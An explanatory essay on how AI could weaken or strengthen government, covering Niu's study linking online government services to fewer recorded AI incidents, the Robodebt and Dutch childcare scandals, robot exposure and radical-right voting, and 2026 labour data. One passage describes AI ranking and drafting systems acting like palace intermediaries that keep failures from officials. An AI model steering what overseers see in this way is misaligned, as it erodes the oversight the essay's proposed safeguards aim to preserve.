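Courts and legislatures can correct a government failure only if they learn about it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues, by analogy with imperial China, that AI could make such failures harder to see. Emperors could not read every report, so they relied on intermediaries to select and summarise them. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs at first carried messages but later decided which ones the emperor saw first. AI systems that find and rank documents and draft decisions could gain similar influence over an official who signs a well-written draft because checking it would take all day.

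Niu tested one implication of this on ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024. The main regression asks whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported failures, contains any incident for country $c$ in year $t$:

$$V_{ct} = \mu_c + \lambda t + \beta\,\text{OSI}_{c,t-1} + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

$V$ is 1 if there was a recorded incident and 0 if not. OSI is a United Nations score, from 0 to 1, for how many services a government provides online and how sophisticated they are. The term $\mu_c$ removes fixed differences between countries, and $\lambda t$ removes a steady trend over time.

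| Outcome | Predictor, one year earlier | Coefficient (standard error) | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any recorded incident** | Online services | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 |
| **Any recorded incident, log-odds** | Online services | −6.337 (3.190) | 48 |
| **Rate of incidents** | Online services | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 |
| **Concentration of AI workers** | Education and skills | 0.492 (0.261) | 80 |

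A rise of 0.1 in the online services score was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. Because there are only ten countries, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from a drop of roughly 21 points to a rise of 1 point. The score had no clear relationship with the rate of incidents.

Fewer recorded failures could mean that digital governments are safer, or that fewer of their failures reach the public. Suppose each failure has the same independent chance of becoming public:

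| | Failures in a year | Chance that each becomes public | Chance of at least one recorded incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary government** | 20 | 10% | 88% |
| **Safer government** | 4 | 10% | 34% |
| **Quieter government** | 20 | 2% | 33% |

In these data, a government with fewer AI failures would look almost identical to one whose failures are reported less often. Niu acknowledges that the study cannot distinguish between them and presents it as a test of plausibility. The evidence is also weak because the UN publishes its scores only every two years, so the 80 observations contain less information than they seem to. The database also covers failures by private companies, and it is unclear why a government's online services would keep those out of the news.

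Two scandals are better evidence that a capable digital government can hide failures for years. In Australia, the "Robodebt" system sent welfare recipients demands for money that many did not owe, and left them to prove the demands wrong. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, based partly on an automated risk score. Both countries scored very highly for digital government. Neither system was advanced AI, but more fluent systems could make bad decisions look even more convincing.

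The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, so a failed automated system can contribute to the fall of a government. The constitutional system continued to function, and the prime minister's party came first in the election two months later.

Niu proposes that agencies record the evidence a system left out as well as the evidence it used, so that failures stay visible. An official would have to examine the evidence before approving an important decision, and someone independent of the team that built the system could block the system's release. These steps are partly intended to slow the work down, and they would.

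### From industrial robots to populist votes

AI could also destabilise governments through the labour market. The closest precedent is industrial robots. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) examines their political effects in Western Europe, using data on 83 elections in 14 countries and the votes of about 100,000 survey respondents.

The main difficulty was deciding who counted as exposed to robots. A factory worker who loses a job to a robot and becomes a cleaner now has an occupation that robots barely affect. The researchers therefore used the job each person would probably have had in the labour market of the early 1990s, judging by age, sex, education and region:

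$$\text{exposure}_i = \Delta R \sum_j P_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the recent growth in the country's stock of robots, $P_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ would have worked in occupation $j$, and $\theta_j$ is how easily machines can do that occupation. If the stock of robots grew by 20%, someone with a 60% chance of factory work ($\theta$ = 0.8) and a 40% chance of other work ($\theta$ = 0.3) would have an exposure of 0.2 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.12. With a 10% chance of factory work and a 90% chance of other work, their exposure would be 0.07.

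Firms also buy more robots when business is good, and good business could itself affect votes. Anelli and colleagues therefore predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in other countries, which local politics is unlikely to influence.

The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), covers 13 countries from 1999 to 2015. A person at the 75th percentile of exposure to robot adoption was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than one at the 25th, according to Bocconi, the researchers' university. Average support for those parties was only about 5%, so this is a large difference. More exposed people were also less likely to have permanent contracts and less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

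The study compares people within the same election, so it can't show how much robots raised the radical right's national vote. Some radical-right parties are also more populist than others, though the two categories overlap a good deal.

These workers did not turn to left-wing parties that promised compensation. Anelli and colleagues suggest that tight budgets had made such promises less credible, and that unions had become too weak to connect workers with the left. PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* reports that the radical left gained too, but significantly less. Anelli also worked on a study of 15 countries in which regions more exposed to robots lost union members because jobs moved to less unionised industries. If AI has a similar effect, it could weaken unions, which help keep a strong state in check.

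### Whether AI has caused a comparable shock

American labour data for 2026 show no comparable shock from AI so far. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs considers the wave of AI layoffs delayed and expects another year of few hires and few layoffs. According to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), employers added 165,000 jobs in October, and the government raised its estimates of job gains for August and September by a combined 84,000.

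Many people expected recent graduates to be among the first workers harmed by AI. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 with that in earlier summers, and with that of older graduates and young people without a degree. They found no significant rise, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

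Studies of whole occupations also find little effect on employment. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) estimates the relationship between AI exposure and employment growth in 686 occupations from 2022 to 2025 at −0.007, with a range from −0.022 to 0.008. The same method gives 0.010 for 2016 to 2019, before generative AI was widely used, so the recent estimate is no larger than ordinary noise. The range still does not rule out a small loss of jobs.

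Low unemployment does not rule out a political effect, however. In Germany, new service jobs made up for the factory jobs lost to robots, but young people found fewer openings in manufacturing. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may likewise be slowing hiring in the United States without raising unemployment.

AI may affect different workers than robots did. In Britain, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) places senior managers, professionals and technical workers at the 69th percentile of exposure to AI on average, and machine operators and workers in elementary jobs at the 14th. High exposure can mean that AI helps people with their work rather than replaces them. Professionals who did lose out would have more savings and better political connections than factory workers, and might support different parties. Although the robot studies are good evidence that automation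 can change votes, they are therefore poor evidence about which parties would gain from AI.

### When the loop would spiral and when it would settle

Suppose a government loses one unit of capacity and therefore manages the next round of AI disruption worse. Angry voters then elect leaders who dismiss experienced officials, as populist mayors did in Italy, and the government loses another $g$ units. If the same thing happens after every round and $g$ is below 1, the total loss is

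$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

With $g$ at 0.3, the total damage is about 1.4 units and the process soon settles. At 0.8, the total is 5 units. If $g$ is 1 or more, each round does at least as much damage as the one before, and the total keeps growing. Nobody has measured $g$, but it depends on several links in a row, so a government can keep it low by breaking any one of them.

A downward spiral is most likely if AI displaces workers in particular regions or professions faster than they can find new jobs, the state cannot tax the gains to help them, and election winners can easily replace the state's experts. The spiral would probably level off if the changes came one occupation at a time over many years, as the labour economist Berger (2026) expects in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*. Compensating displaced workers would also help. Colantone points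 out that firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so governments have something to tax, and the same may be true of AI.

Growing state capacity can also reinforce itself. An executive that uses AI to monitor opponents and replace reluctant officials faces less resistance when it wants to go further. This loop would stabilize if courts, legislators and auditors could examine the government's AI systems and shut them down while the executive still depended on people who might refuse its orders.
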